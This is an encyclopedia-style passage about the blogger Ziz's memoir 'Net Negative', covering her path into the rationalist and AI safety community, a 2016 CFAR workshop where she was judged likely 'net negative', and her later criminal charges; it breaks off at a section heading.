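# Ziz's account on Sinceriously of joining, and breaking with, the rationalist and AI safety community

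## Ziz, her blog and the organisations she wrote about

Ziz LaSota, who writes as Ziz, is an American blogger who trained in computer engineering. In the 2010s she belonged to the rationalist community, a movement around the forum LessWrong, centred on the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members study reasoning and worry about the danger from advanced AI. She donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on that danger, and went to workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit spun off from MIRI. By the end of 2019 she had broken with both, and police had arrested her at a protest against a CFAR event. She gives her own account of this on her blog, Sinceriously.

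She started Sinceriously around 2016 with advice on motivation, moved on to ethics, and later used it to publish accusations against MIRI and CFAR. The Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY, in *Woman with ties to cultlike group appears in court*, lists her subjects as veganism, gender identity and artificial intelligence. These subjects overlap on the blog. Ziz was a vegan before she took an interest in AI, and in her memoir *Net Negative* she recalls that her first concern on learning about AI was how to make it benefit all sentient life, including animals. She also takes much of her vocabulary from fiction. She calls a change in her outlook, after which she says her thoughts became less constrained, her "journey to the dark side", a reference to Star Wars, and she uses the plot of a superhero video game to make a point about loyalty.

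### Later notoriety and legal position

Most people who know Ziz's name today know it from crime reporting. Prosecutors have charged several of her associates over killings in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont. These killings are among six deaths between 2022 and 2025 that the press connects with a group it calls the Zizians. Her lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, the Baltimore news outlet The Banner reported in June 2026. No homicide charge against Ziz herself appears in the reporting up to November 2026.

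She faces other charges, most of them from a single arrest. On 16 February 2025 Maryland state police detained her and two companions near Frostburg, in the west of the state, after a landowner found them living in box trucks. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* lists the state charges against the three as possession of LSD, possession of LSD with intent to deliver it, multiple gun violations, trespassing and hindering a police officer. Their trial was due to begin in February 2026, but the court postponed it to June. In late June, VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026) described the state charges as still pending.

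The federal case concerns only guns. In June 2025 a grand jury indicted her for possessing firearms and ammunition as a fugitive from justice, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland (*Alaskan Individual Charged with Possessing Firearms and Ammunition as a Fugitive*). Federal law prohibits gun possession by people who have fled a state to avoid prosecution. She pleaded not guilty in Baltimore that November, The Banner reported, and has asked the court to dismiss the charge as a violation of her Second Amendment rights.

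On 12 March 2026 her lawyer told the judge, James Bredar, that there was reason to believe she was mentally incompetent to stand trial. Bredar granted the request for an evaluation (CP24, *Leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed*, 2026). In the latest news, from 12 November, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she will represent herself in the federal case. American courts allow this only if a defendant is competent to stand trial, so she was presumably not found incompetent.

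The word "fugitive" refers to two older matters. WHYY reported that authorities allege she faked her death to evade charges from the 2019 protest in California. In early 2023, Pennsylvania authorities charged her with disorderly conduct and with obstructing the investigation of a double killing, and they allege that she then disappeared again. Neither charge accuses her of taking part in the killings. The criminal cases concern events years after those in her memoir, and they do not establish what people said to one another at a CFAR workshop in 2016.

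### MIRI and CFAR in the 2010s

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a name it kept until 2013. In the 2010s its researchers worked mostly on mathematics and theory. They expected that a machine far more capable than humans would pursue whatever goals it ended up with, and that nobody would be able to correct a mistake in those goals later. So they thought somebody had to work out in advance how such a machine should reason and what goals it should have. Ziz calls this programme "AI alignment from clean math". Alignment is now the usual name for the problem of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend.

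Yudkowsky was also the community's most influential writer. His essays formed the core of LessWrong. His long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would, brought in many readers who would not have read a paper on decision theory. Ziz refers to it repeatedly and expects her readers to know it.

CFAR, which started in 2012, taught habits of clear reasoning at residential workshops lasting several days. Part of the rationale was that clever people easily fool themselves about AI risk, so training better thinkers might do as much for safety as working directly on the mathematics, as MIRI did. Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, had previously worked at MIRI, and the two organisations were neighbours in Berkeley for much of the decade. CFAR also held events for people already committed to AI safety, including the Workshop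 on AI Safety Strategy (WAISS), which Ziz attended in 2016. Participants had to read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on what might happen if we build machines more intelligent than ourselves.

In 2012, a newcomer worried about AI had few places to go. OpenAI did not exist, and hardly any universities offered work on the problem. The natural course was to read LessWrong, donate to MIRI, ask someone there how to be useful, and eventually attend a CFAR workshop, which is roughly what Ziz did. Newcomers therefore got teaching, career advice and an assessment of their potential from one small circle. Falling out with that circle could mean losing access to the whole field, a serious loss for anyone who believed the field would decide the fate of the world.

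### The ideas she took from them

"Friendly AI" was the community's older name for an advanced AI whose goals are good for those it affects. The term doesn't specify who counts among those affected, and many in the community wrote as if only humans did. Ziz included every being that can feel. She writes that she did not trust humans, most of whom are indifferent to animals, to build a future that was good on balance. On that view, MIRI could achieve its own goals and the result could still be a catastrophe.

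A "singleton" is a single agent that decides the future of the world. Bostrom introduced the term for any world order with one decision-maker, which might be a world government. In the community's discussions it more often meant a superintelligent AI, and Ziz writes of "the singleton", as if one were coming. If one agent is going to settle the future, and its goals become fixed when people build it, then the present and each person who works on the problem or argues about it matter mainly through their influence on that agent.

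One career plan for people who believed this, popular among effective altruists (people who try to use evidence and arithmetic to do the most good), was "earning to give", which meant taking well-paid work and donating much of the income. A good programmer who would make a mediocre researcher can use a programmer's salary to pay for a better one. The argument holds if the field is short of money, but if it is short of able people, sending them off to earn is a waste. In 2012, Ziz asked Salamon whether to do research or earn to give.

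The phrase that gives the memoir its title applies the same arithmetic to the person. Somebody is "net negative" if their efforts will, in expectation, make the outcome worse. Suppose that a good long-run future has the value V. A newcomer's work raises the probability of reaching it by a, the same newcomer's blunders lower it by b, and supporting them costs c in other people's time and money. The expected effect of that person is then

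(a − b) × V − c

and the person is net negative when the total falls below zero. Good intentions do not rule this out. A well-meaning engineer may speed up the building of dangerous systems more than the work of making them safe, or may attach a scandal to the field, so that the people building AI stop listening to its warnings.

Members of the community generally set V very high because it covers everyone who might ever live, so c hardly matters. The sign of the total then depends on the difference between a and b, which are both tiny and which nobody can measure. Talent and determination don't help settle it, because they can increase both. It has to be settled by judgement, and newcomers who distrust their own will look for someone senior to rely on. Ziz did so at WAISS, where, by her account, the lecturers told participants that most people entering the field would probably be net negative.

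### *Net Negative* as evidence

The post briefly covers the years from 2012 as background, then spends most of its length on WAISS. It opens without a date, but Ziz calls her memories "old frayed" ones, "mainly from 2016", which puts the writing some years after the events. She says she went back to the location to help her remember. She warns that she has probably made a couple of minor mistakes of sequence, and that she guessed where the order seemed unimportant. Later she adds that her account of the week's remaining conversations, except for the ending, may be out of order. The post is therefore weak evidence for any argument that depends on who said what first.

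The workshop ran under a modified Chatham House Rule. The usual rule lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they do not reveal who said it. Ziz gives CFAR's version as "things were said but not by people", with an exception for the lectures. She later received a partial exemption, which let her tell a few carefully chosen people, without disguise, what one participant had said. Her post refers to three participants by letter and calls each of them "they". Person A is the senior figure whose judgement she sought, Person B is a colleague or follower of A, and Person C is another participant. Comments beneath the post identify Person A as Salamon. When Ziz writes about events outside the workshop, she names people, including Salamon and Yudkowsky.

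She is careful to acknowledge the limits of her memory. She often qualifies other people's remarks with "something like" or "I forget", and gives the length of a trial period that Person A suggested as "a year (or was it two)". She often uses square brackets for what she thought but did not say, or what she came to understand later. She introduces one line of reasoning as "my current attempt to vocalize what I believed then". A writer who wanted only to build a case against CFAR would have had little reason to include these qualifications. She also admits things that reflect badly on her, including that a plan she brought to the workshop would probably have done harm.

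Ziz is not a neutral witness. She wrote after years of growing hostility towards the people she describes, and the most important conversations were between two people, one of whom she does not name. The memoir is strongest as a record of her own reasoning, which she reconstructs in great detail, often to her own discomfort. It is a fair guide to the topics of the conversations but a poor one to their exact words. It is weakest on other people's motives, where she relies mostly on impressions. For instance, she remembers "getting the impression" that Person A wanted to persuade her to eat meat, but Person A might remember the same exchange as small talk about diet.

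The text survives in a copy of the blog on a separate site, so its wording is only as reliable as the copying. Other posts on Sinceriously cover more of the story. *My Journey to the Dark Side* is named after the change of outlook that Ziz places shortly before the workshop, and *Rationalist Fleet* after the project, begun in 2017, to house members of the community on boats.

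## From first reading about AI risk to the Bay Area, 2012 to 2016

Ziz, already a vegan, found LessWrong through Brian Tomasik, an American essayist. According to Wikipedia's *Brian Tomasik*, he works on wild animal suffering and has written about the moral standing of insects and artificial minds. Finding the forum through someone who shared her worry about animals shaped what she wanted from the field.

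### Why she wanted to work on AI

Tomasik is a negative utilitarian. Classical utilitarians judge an outcome by its total happiness minus its total suffering. Negative utilitarians give priority to reducing suffering, and the strictest count nothing else. An empty world contains no suffering, so by the strict standard no inhabited world can be better, and a strict negative utilitarian seems bound to prefer the end of all life to its continuation. Few negative utilitarians want anyone to act on this notorious conclusion, and Ziz thought Tomasik's main effect was probably to talk others out of doing so.

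In *Net Negative* she says that she was not a negative utilitarian, and that she had to correct a person at WAISS who took her for one. It scared her that even Tomasik "didn't care about good things". But she took seriously the negative utilitarians' question of whether it was right to help humanity survive if she could never get the singleton to serve all sentient life. She assumed that she couldn't, because other humans would set its goals and most humans eat animals.

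Her problem can be written as a comparison. Let p be the probability that a future built by humans is good on balance, G how good it would be in that case, and B how bad it would be otherwise. Somebody who counts both happiness and suffering should help humanity survive if

p × G > (1 − p) × B

A strict negative utilitarian sets G to zero, so the condition always fails. For Ziz, the answer depended on the estimates. She recalls feeling uncertain until she resolved to decide the matter, however unqualified she was. Then, she writes, most of the uncertainty vanished, and rough estimates showed that the comparisons were "not at all close". She doesn't give the estimates, but she says that before she started donating in 2012 she had sided with "team human", although she thought the negative utilitarians had better values in some ways.

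At WAISS she defended her right to make such a choice alone. The usual objection is the "unilateralist's curse". If ten people can each take a drastic step alone, it happens as soon as the most optimistic of them favours it, so drastic steps happen too often even when everybody means well. The standard remedy is to defer to the group. Ziz replied that this hardly applied to her, since nobody else had her information and values. Someone (she forgets whether it was Person A or Person B) then asked what would happen if her values themselves were wrong. She answered that if her values favoured ending the world, she had better work that out and act accordingly, but that she had already decided to try to save it. Her answer assumes that her values are right, which was the point in dispute.

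Ziz sided with humanity but did not trust it. Her distrust went beyond farming, which might end by itself if a superintelligent AI could give people meat without animals. She writes that she would feel this distrust even if nobody had any practical reason to prey on animals. Her experience of the community made it worse. She thought Yudkowsky used "sentient" (able to feel) to mean "sapient" (able to reason), a confusion that could leave every animal out of a project to write values into a machine. When she compared animals with human infants, some rationalists were willing to deny that infants mattered in themselves either. She describes a constant fear that if she came to regard these people as her own group, their values would leak into hers.

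She was therefore about to give money to people she distrusted on the question she cared about most, and to take their career advice. She did so because she thought they were almost the only people who understood what would determine the future.

### The advice of 2012

Salamon had publicly invited people to discuss how to improve the outcome of the singleton. Ziz responded by asking about research and earning to give. Earning to give was closer to her existing plan to become a computer engineer. She also planned to go to graduate school, and admits to "an irrational attachment to the idea".

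By her account, Salamon's answer was a sort of compromise: go to graduate school, find a co-founder there, drop out, and earn to give through startups. The reason was higher expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. To take invented figures, an engineer who gives $50,000 a year for ten years gives $500,000. A founder with a 1 percent chance of making $100 million to give away has an expected donation of $1 million, despite a 99 percent chance of giving nothing. Most people would sensibly refuse that gamble with their own living, but it looks better for a donor, because the cause can spread the risk over many donors and needs only a few of them to succeed.

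The 1 percent figure is the weak point, because nobody could have known it for a student who had not yet met a co-founder, and halving it removes the whole advantage in this example. The advice also left half of her question unanswered, since it sent her towards money without settling whether she could have done research. Still, it was ordinary advice for its time and place, and Ziz doesn't present it as a betrayal. She says that it "sort of became my plan". In 2016 she still thought a startup was her best route, and told people at WAISS that she could probably give about ten million dollars within ten years, though she expected that to be too little and too late.

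### Graduate school and the first CFAR workshop

Ziz received a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from the University of Alaska Fairbanks in 2013, then studied for a master's at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign from 2013 to 2014 and left without graduating. She had carried out the first and third steps of the plan, but the second failed because she met nobody who seemed right as a co-founder. She wonders whether she should have networked better, or committed herself to dropping out instead of "finishing all my classes with good grades". She seems to have left with the coursework largely done and the thesis unfinished, judging by that remark and her mention of a thesis adviser. Looking back, she thinks graduate school is a poor place to find a co-founder.

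Ziz next describes her first CFAR workshop, which she does not date. She writes that Salamon told her she seemed as if she "could be strategically important", and helped her break free of the influence of the thesis adviser, whom Ziz calls abusive. She gives no details of what the adviser did. The passage is short and plainly grateful, although the same post elsewhere accuses Salamon of abusing her trust. This support, along with Salamon's earlier career advice, helps explain why Ziz later gave so much weight to Salamon's opinion of her.

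### A test for startup ideas

In 2014 Ziz missed a lecture by Yudkowsky because the scheduling was confusing. She asked five people in the room whether they would like a repeat, and when all five said yes, she took them to Yudkowsky to show him there was demand. He shouted the question to the room, and about thirty people wanted to come. Ziz found a room for it, but someone else turned out to have booked it for part of the time.

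The lecture was an early version of Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which is about when an outsider can expect to see something that experts and markets have missed. He began with advice he credited to the startup investor Paul Graham, which was to judge startups by their founders and ignore the idea. Yudkowsky thought this went too far. In his view, investors had stopped judging ideas because they had so often judged them badly, but a startup still needs a good idea.

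His own method, as Ziz remembers it, was to look for some way in which the world is broken and then ask why nobody has fixed it. A profitable repair that anyone could make should already have happened, so there is usually an obstacle, and the same obstacle will stop a newcomer. He listed three:

- Lemon markets, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad. They refuse to pay extra for quality, and sellers of good products give up.
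- Regulation, where the law forbids the repair or makes it too expensive.
- Network effects, where a product is useful because many people already use it. A better rival with no users cannot get started.

If none of these accounts for the fault, the idea may be a real opening. The example was Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who noticed that no other search engine used machine learning. Yudkowsky said the honest answer to why none did was "I dunno", and that it was a mistake to invent a psychological explanation, such as that people feared the machine. Sometimes too few people had been able to think of the idea. A founder had to learn to notice what was broken and then wait.

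The test is better at ruling ideas out than at picking them, because it covers only three obstacles and a person who has missed a fourth would also say "I dunno." The Google example is shaky too. Google's early advantage came from ranking pages by the links that pointed to them, which is not what people usually mean by machine learning, so either Yudkowsky simplified the history or Ziz remembered a simplified version of it.

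In 2015, Ziz applied the test to startups where she was seeking a job that would take her to the Bay Area. She asked about their business models and checked the answers against Yudkowsky's list. One of the startups was Zenefits, which gave small companies free personnel software and earned commissions on their employees' health insurance. Ziz had heard that its business depended on a loophole allowing kickbacks that would ordinarily be illegal.

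This gave her an idea that went against the lecture, in which Yudkowsky had put regulation among the things a founder cannot fix. As she understood it, Zenefits had made good money by finding a gap in the regulation, and the gap was valuable because the law kept competitors out. She began to look for trades that people wanted to make and the government was preventing. The search eventually led her to the startup idea that she took to WAISS.

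### The "journey to the dark side"

What Ziz calls her journey to the dark side took place between the job search and the workshop. It started when she worked briefly for a startup that, she says, took advantage of her. A friend, who was also something of a teacher to her, told her that the company had hired her to "maintain a social reality", presumably the appearance of a serious business, rather than to do engineering. The friend sent her "The Gervais Principle", a series of essays on office life that Venkatesh Rao began in 2009 and named after Ricky Gervais, co-creator of the sitcom *The Office*.

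*Book Review The Gervais Principle*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats Rao's principle as the most cynical in a series of principles about the workplace. The Peter Principle of 1969 held that people rise until they reach a job they do badly, and the Dilbert Principle of 1995 that companies promote incompetent staff to get them out of the way. Rao divides people at work into three types. "Losers" exchange their time for pay and know that it is a poor bargain. The "clueless" believe in the company and are loyal to it, though it will not be loyal to them. "Sociopaths" see how the company works and use it for their own ends, which includes promoting the hardest-working losers into the clueless middle. The newsletter *Sociopaths and the Gervais Principle* describes several of its author's acquaintances as haunted by Rao's essays, and a few as reviewing their professional relationships as a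 result.

In Rao's terms, Ziz had been clueless, an engineer who thought that the engineering was the point. She resolved to become a sociopath, reasoning that otherwise she would keep wasting her efforts through similar mistakes and the world would still perish. She took from Rao that sociopaths give up empathy, and happiness with it, and destroy meaning to create power. She adds that by empathy she means a certain part of people's social instincts, which one can lose without losing compassion. She was willing to give up meaning because, she writes, "I wanted this world to live on."

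Her post *My Journey to the Dark Side* turns this into advice: "Reject morality. Never do the right thing because it's the right thing." She tells readers to use the idea of the right thing only to predict what others will think. She then writes that whatever first made them care about doing right should find some other way to express itself. Readers are supposed to keep their concern for others but no longer let society's rules govern it. This step suggests that the post is not the open endorsement of evil that some LessWrong readers have taken it to be.

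The argument has some force for a vegan with her views. She believed that nearly everyone around her took part in an enormous wrong and thought it normal, so their approval was poor evidence of anything. She also thought that a person could do better unaided. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had anticipated much of later moral progress, including concern for animals, and in a comment under *Net Negative* she writes that he did so just by trying, without any special insight into ethics. She found it safest to think of herself as a villain, because she feared that if she flinched from being at odds with society, others would use the flinch to corrupt her.

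She also hoped it would give her an advantage. Many people would make great sacrifices for a cause, but they still expected honour or a place in heaven. Ziz was prepared to sacrifice her reputation too, so she looked for useful things others had left undone for fear of disgrace.

She writes that the change made her see most people's dealings with one another as predatory, and she concluded that if she continued, she would never again be able to bear close friendship or romance. She used pain, grief and anger as her main motives because she thought they made her more effective. She felt terrible all the time, though she says this did not affect her work.

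In arguing for the change, she doesn't mention that ordinary moral rules against deceit, lawbreaking and betrayal also protect people from their own bad reasoning, because the rules hold even when someone has a clever argument for an exception. Someone who drops them has only their own judgement to rely on. Ziz noticed this danger herself within months, and by the time of WAISS she was afraid that her determination exceeded her wisdom.

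### Her dates and other people's

Press accounts often treat her move to California as the start of the story. *The Zizians*, for instance, goes from her degree and a NASA internship to her arrival in the Bay Area in 2016 with the ambition of earning to give. By her own account, she had held that ambition for at least four years by then and had already discussed it with Salamon. Romano (2025), in the Vox article *The post-rationalist murder spree's so-called "cult" leader has finally been arrested. What?*, comes closer to her account, writing that Ziz joined the community through LessWrong in 2012 and moved from Alaska in 2016.

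The university dates support her chronology. She was still an undergraduate in 2012, as her question about graduate school implies, and the year or so in Illinois fits her story of going for a master's and dropping out. The phrase "from Alaska" leaves out the time she lived and studied in Illinois before moving to the Bay Area.

The year of the move is less certain. Ziz says only that she was applying for jobs in 2015 in order to move, so she could equally have arrived late that year or in 2016. If she arrived in 2016, and if the startup that took advantage of her was in the Bay Area, then the job, her reading of Rao, her dark-side turn and WAISS all fell within a single year. That fits her description of the turn as "recent" when she discussed it at the workshop.

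## The 2016 workshop and the question of doing more harm than good

Ziz applied to WAISS at Person A's suggestion. By then she had a startup idea and plenty of determination, but she writes in *Net Negative* that the world was complicated and she did not feel she knew what she was doing. The preparatory reading, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, seemed likely to help. She found it so dense that she sampled several random passages to estimate how long the whole book would take. She estimated that it would take most of her free time before the workshop, and she spent that time reading it.

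There is little outside evidence about WAISS. MIRI (2017) mentioned in its March newsletter that staff had gone to a CFAR retreat on AI safety strategy, so CFAR did hold such events, though that retreat may have been a later one. Ziz describes several days of lectures and group exercises, with long private conversations in the evenings and between classes.

### The exercises

The mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask scientists in other fields what their most important problems were, and then why they weren't working on them. CFAR turned this habit into an exercise called the Hamming circle. CFAR!Duncan's *Appendix*, part of CFAR's handbook, describes four or five people spending 20 to 30 minutes on each person's question. Ziz kept her most important problem secret. Instead, she told the group that she felt terrible all the time, which she thought they might be able to help with. Person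 A was in her circle, and the two talked about it again afterwards.

Ziz puts this exercise early, before days of further talks, which is a little odd. Another *Appendix* to the handbook, on how to run the circles, puts them on the next-to-last evening of CFAR workshops, so that participants had time to get to know one another first. WAISS may have had a different timetable, or Ziz may have misremembered the order.

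In a doom circle, the group tells each member in turn, bluntly but with compassion, why they are doomed. *Doom Circles*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a "blindsight" rule that people who hardly know the person should still give their first impression, since others will probably form the same one. The guide repeats a warning from the original CFAR alumni workshop that it might push people harder than most CFAR events. At WAISS the group opened each round by bowing to the "doom gods". Ziz swore at the gods instead, which Person A liked and joined in. Ziz gave her forecast of ten million dollars, too little and too late, as her own doom. When others said they felt morally worth only half a person, she told them they could weigh one life against seven billion without pretending that theirs counted for less than one.

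### The startup idea and the anecdote about Shane Legg

Ziz took Person A out onto the deck to discuss her startup idea and asked for more confidentiality than the workshop rule provided. Person A agreed, with exceptions for something like a serious crime, and gave terrorism as an example. The idea was an online marketplace for a trade that the law forbids in one form and permits in another. Ziz hoped to pass off the forbidden form as the permitted one and take a share of each sale. She had spent a couple of weeks studying the law and considering whether to host the servers in another state, move abroad or run the marketplace anonymously, and she accepted a high chance of going to prison.

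Person A objected that it would damage the field's reputation. The people building AI would one day have to coordinate, Person A argued, and they would not listen to a movement associated with anything "sketch". Ziz asked what would happen if she hid her motives. Person A replied that such secrets get out, perhaps through a best friend, and Ziz had already mentioned the idea to two rationalist friends. She gave up the idea immediately. The objection was good because the money would have come from one donor, while a scandal would have hurt everybody in the field. In a later comment she gives a different reason for rejecting the idea, which is that money is not worth that much and there are safer ways to get it.

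At the workshop she also heard an anecdote about Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Ziz doesn't say who told it or how they knew. Legg supposedly came to MIRI in its early days and pleaded with its researchers to change course. He told them that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, would set off an intelligence explosion, and that their mathematical approach would take too long. If they would not find a way to make deep learning friendly, he said, he would have to try himself. He then co-founded DeepMind, "very likely to make things worse", as Ziz puts it. DeepMind dates from 2010, two years before the results that convinced most researchers of deep learning's power, so the retelling may exaggerate Legg's foresight.

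The story frightened her whether or not it was accurate. In it, Legg is clever and sincere, and he acts alone because he thinks it is right. Ziz writes that she "figuratively heard my own voice in the quotes". She feared that someone would one day tell her she was making the same mistake, and that she would answer that, unlike him, she was right.

### The verdict and the offer to leave

The lecturers warned that most people entering the field would probably be net negative, which struck Ziz as a strange belief for people who were recruiting. CFAR was recruiting that year, and *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $111,757 for a separate CFAR workshop for 45 promising AI students. But recruiting is compatible with the lecturers' belief if a few newcomers do a great deal of good. For example, if nine recruits each had an effect of −1 and a tenth had an effect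 of +20, their combined effect would be +11. CFAR may also have hoped that training would make some of the net-negative recruits net positive. Neither explanation would tell a recruit whether she herself was likely to be net negative.

Ziz asked Person A whether they expected her to be net negative, and Person A said yes. She told them she felt something like "dazed" and "sad" and might leave the field. Her best guess is that Person A later attributed this judgment to the conversation after the Hamming circle, not to the startup idea. In that conversation, she had described her distress, part of which was over her decision not to transition. Since the lecturers thought most newcomers were net negative, Person A's answer may have been little evidence about her in particular.

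She slept for the rest of the day and woke up with a plan. If at least two of three judges voted that she would be net negative, she would leave effective altruism, AI risk and the rationalist community for good. She offered this as a confident prediction, because she never made promises. The judges were to be Person A and two others she thought qualified. She doesn't name those two, but a comment she wrote later suggests they were Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI.

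Her plan for leaving was to move, probably to Seattle, live an ordinary life, slowly abandon her email and Facebook accounts, and tell anyone who asked that she had burned out. She would probably stay vegan but make no other unusual effort to improve the world, because she considered such efforts a slippery slope. Person A asked whether she would still read the community's writing. She thought even that was dangerous, because it might give a person with bad judgement some influence on the singleton.

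This was more drastic than the verdict required. Someone who is net negative can become net positive by giving up only the harmful part of their work. A quiet donor with an engineering salary is unlikely to cause a scandal. Ziz does not record either of them raising this possibility.

In return, she wanted Person A's peers to spend at least one full day evaluating her. She counted their lost time as a downside of her existence. She did not ask for a week, because she thought there might be many determined, clever fools like herself and wanted it to be practical to judge them all.

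Person A proposed talking to Ziz before involving the peers. Person A would see whether they could explain to her how not to be net negative, and the talks would also make their judgement more accurate. Ziz would talk to Person B and Person C as well. She accepted, and in her account the vote never took place. Person A later asked about keeping her around for a trial period and judging her at the end. She replied that by then she would very probably no longer be someone who trusted other people's judgement in this way.

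Person B told Ziz that she was trying to gain power by sacrificing what she loved, and that when everyone does this the balance of power stays the same. Person B added that people on such a path had a pathological inability to cooperate. Person C was mostly supportive and said that her leaving sounded awful.

### The last judge

Ziz explained her offer with an idea from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed a goal for a Friendly AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together, and then act on the wishes that agreed. Yudkowsky preferred this to a list of moral rules because he expected any programmer to get some of the rules wrong.

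The method might fail too, so perhaps somebody should check the predicted result before the AI irrevocably starts work. Yudkowsky saw a danger in this as well, because Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from much of the America of 2000, including interracial marriage, and could have vetoed a better future. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and return one bit of information, yes or no. The programmers could then switch the project off but not steer it. After a "no" they might try another design, but he thought more than three tries would show incompetence. Choosing among three designs would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen would give them 4. He left open whether a Friendly AI would need a Last Judge at all.

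Ziz put herself in the position of the AI. She thought Person A was too cautious and the whole institution made too little real effort, but that a mediocre judge could still be useful for a crude decision. She had in mind the saying that "the tails come apart", which means that two qualities that usually go together diverge at the extremes. For example, students with good marks tend to make better researchers, but the student with the highest marks is seldom the best researcher. Similarly, the first few bits of the judges' guidance would probably improve on her acting alone, but further guidance might make things worse. She would therefore accept a yes or a no, but refused to bind herself with anything like the oath Harry has to swear in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to keep him from destroying the world.

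The comparison has weaknesses. A Last Judge would look at a superintelligence's prediction of the outcome, whereas Ziz's judges would have had a day of conversation and their own guesses. Yudkowsky also gave a general rule not to trust anything until you see that it works better than you do, and the one clear case of this Ziz had seen was Person A's better judgement about publicity. Finally, he allowed the off switch because using it would leave humanity no worse off than before, but humanity would be worse off if the judges wrongly sent away a capable person.

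Person A's talks with Ziz also went far beyond one bit. Person A told her that she had jumped from Rao's "clueless" to his "sociopaths" and should learn to be a "loser". They recommended theories of adult development and Dostoyevsky's *Demons*, although the plot she remembers them describing sounds more like *Crime and Punishment*. They also asked about her gender and sexuality. She found these questions intrusive and irrelevant but answered because she thought the fate of the world might depend on it. In Yudkowsky's terms, she had offered an off switch and Person A was using it as a steering wheel. Ziz writes that she let Person A's power over her "scope creep".

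### The unilateralist's curse

The other borrowed idea in these talks was new in print. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model it with N well-meaning people whose estimates of a step's value contain random errors. If a harmful step looks good to any one of them with probability p, the probability that it looks good to at least one is

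1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the step's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person would then mistakenly take the step about 16 percent of the time, but in a group of four, at least one person would do so about half the time. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, although many others could have done so before him and had not.

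Ziz was especially vulnerable because she looked for actions that others had avoided for fear of disgrace. Some of those people may have held back because the action was a bad idea.

Ziz's defence was that nobody else had her information and values. Her private information does not exempt her, because everyone in the model has some, which is why their estimates differ. Her values are a stronger defence, because the model assumes that everyone has the same goal, and a person who gives moral weight to animals would be deferring to people who mostly do not. Ziz told Person A that if they disagreed about whether she was net negative because their values differed, she would follow her own. She recalls that Person A seemed surprised and offended. However, a vote without reasons from three judges would not have told her whether they disagreed with her about facts or about values.

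In an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas describe a remedy close to what she offered. People would keep their own opinions but let the group, or one member of it, decide what to do: "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias if everyone followed it.

Requiring two votes out of three also protected her against the opposite error. The curse works in reverse when any one member of a group can block something good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three independent judges has a 30 percent chance of wrongly condemning a newcomer who would do good. Requiring two votes instead of one cuts the chance that she has to leave from 66 percent to 22 percent. Ziz's position was worse because Person A had already said yes. If that verdict was wrong, the chance of at least one more wrong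 vote was 51 percent, and probably higher if the other judges shared Person A's assumptions.

People still dispute how much anyone should conform. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a later reply, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede history does not clearly support their principle.

### Weighing the tails

Later in the week, Person A explained the verdict more fully. According to Ziz, Person A thought she would most likely have a very slightly positive effect, but that this was outweighed by the small chance of her doing great harm. Ziz answered that she was mostly concerned with the small chance of her doing great good, where she saw nearly all the expected value of her life.

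Invented numbers show how both could be reasonable. In each row of this table, the remaining probability is for no effect at all.

| Chance of +1 | Chance of −100 | Chance of +100 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 0% | −4.2 |
| 80% | 5% | 5% | +0.8 |
| 80% | 5% | 4% | −0.2 |

In the first row, Person A's reasoning gives 0.80 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.2, so a person who will probably do a little good should stay away. With a 5 percent chance of a triumph, as in the second row, she should stay, but with only a 4 percent chance, she should leave.

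Nobody could have distinguished 4 percent from 5 percent. Among a hundred people just like Ziz, the difference is one person, and luck alone would shift the count by about two. Person A did not have a hundred such people to look at, or a record of how they had turned out. The sizes of the outcomes are guesses too. If the worst case is −120 instead of −100, the second row also falls to −0.2.

When Ziz asked what was in the left tail, Person A said they were afraid she would do something bad for the rationality community, some kind of large-scale drama. Both of them more or less believed that the world's survival depended on the community, so a scandal that damaged it could be as serious to them as a catastrophe.

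Person A's view that the world's chances were poor gave Ziz a good argument for taking risks. If the chance of survival were, say, 10 percent, one person could lower it by at most 10 points but could in principle raise it by 90. The possible gain is therefore larger than the possible loss, but that doesn't make it likely. One person can cause a scandal alone in an afternoon, while saving the world would take skill, luck and the cooperation of many others.

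The talks also began to affect what they were meant to assess. Person A asked what Ziz would do if they tried to get her out of the community anyway. She said she would regard it as a betrayal of what she had told them in confidence, and would retaliate with a LessWrong post accusing them of prejudice. Half of her was surprised to hear this, but she decided that deterrence was necessary. To Person A, it must have sounded much like the drama they were worried about. It also gave Person A a personal stake in the outcome of the evaluation. Years later, Ziz came to believe that the evaluation had been meant to screen out potential whistleblowers.

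### The course of circling

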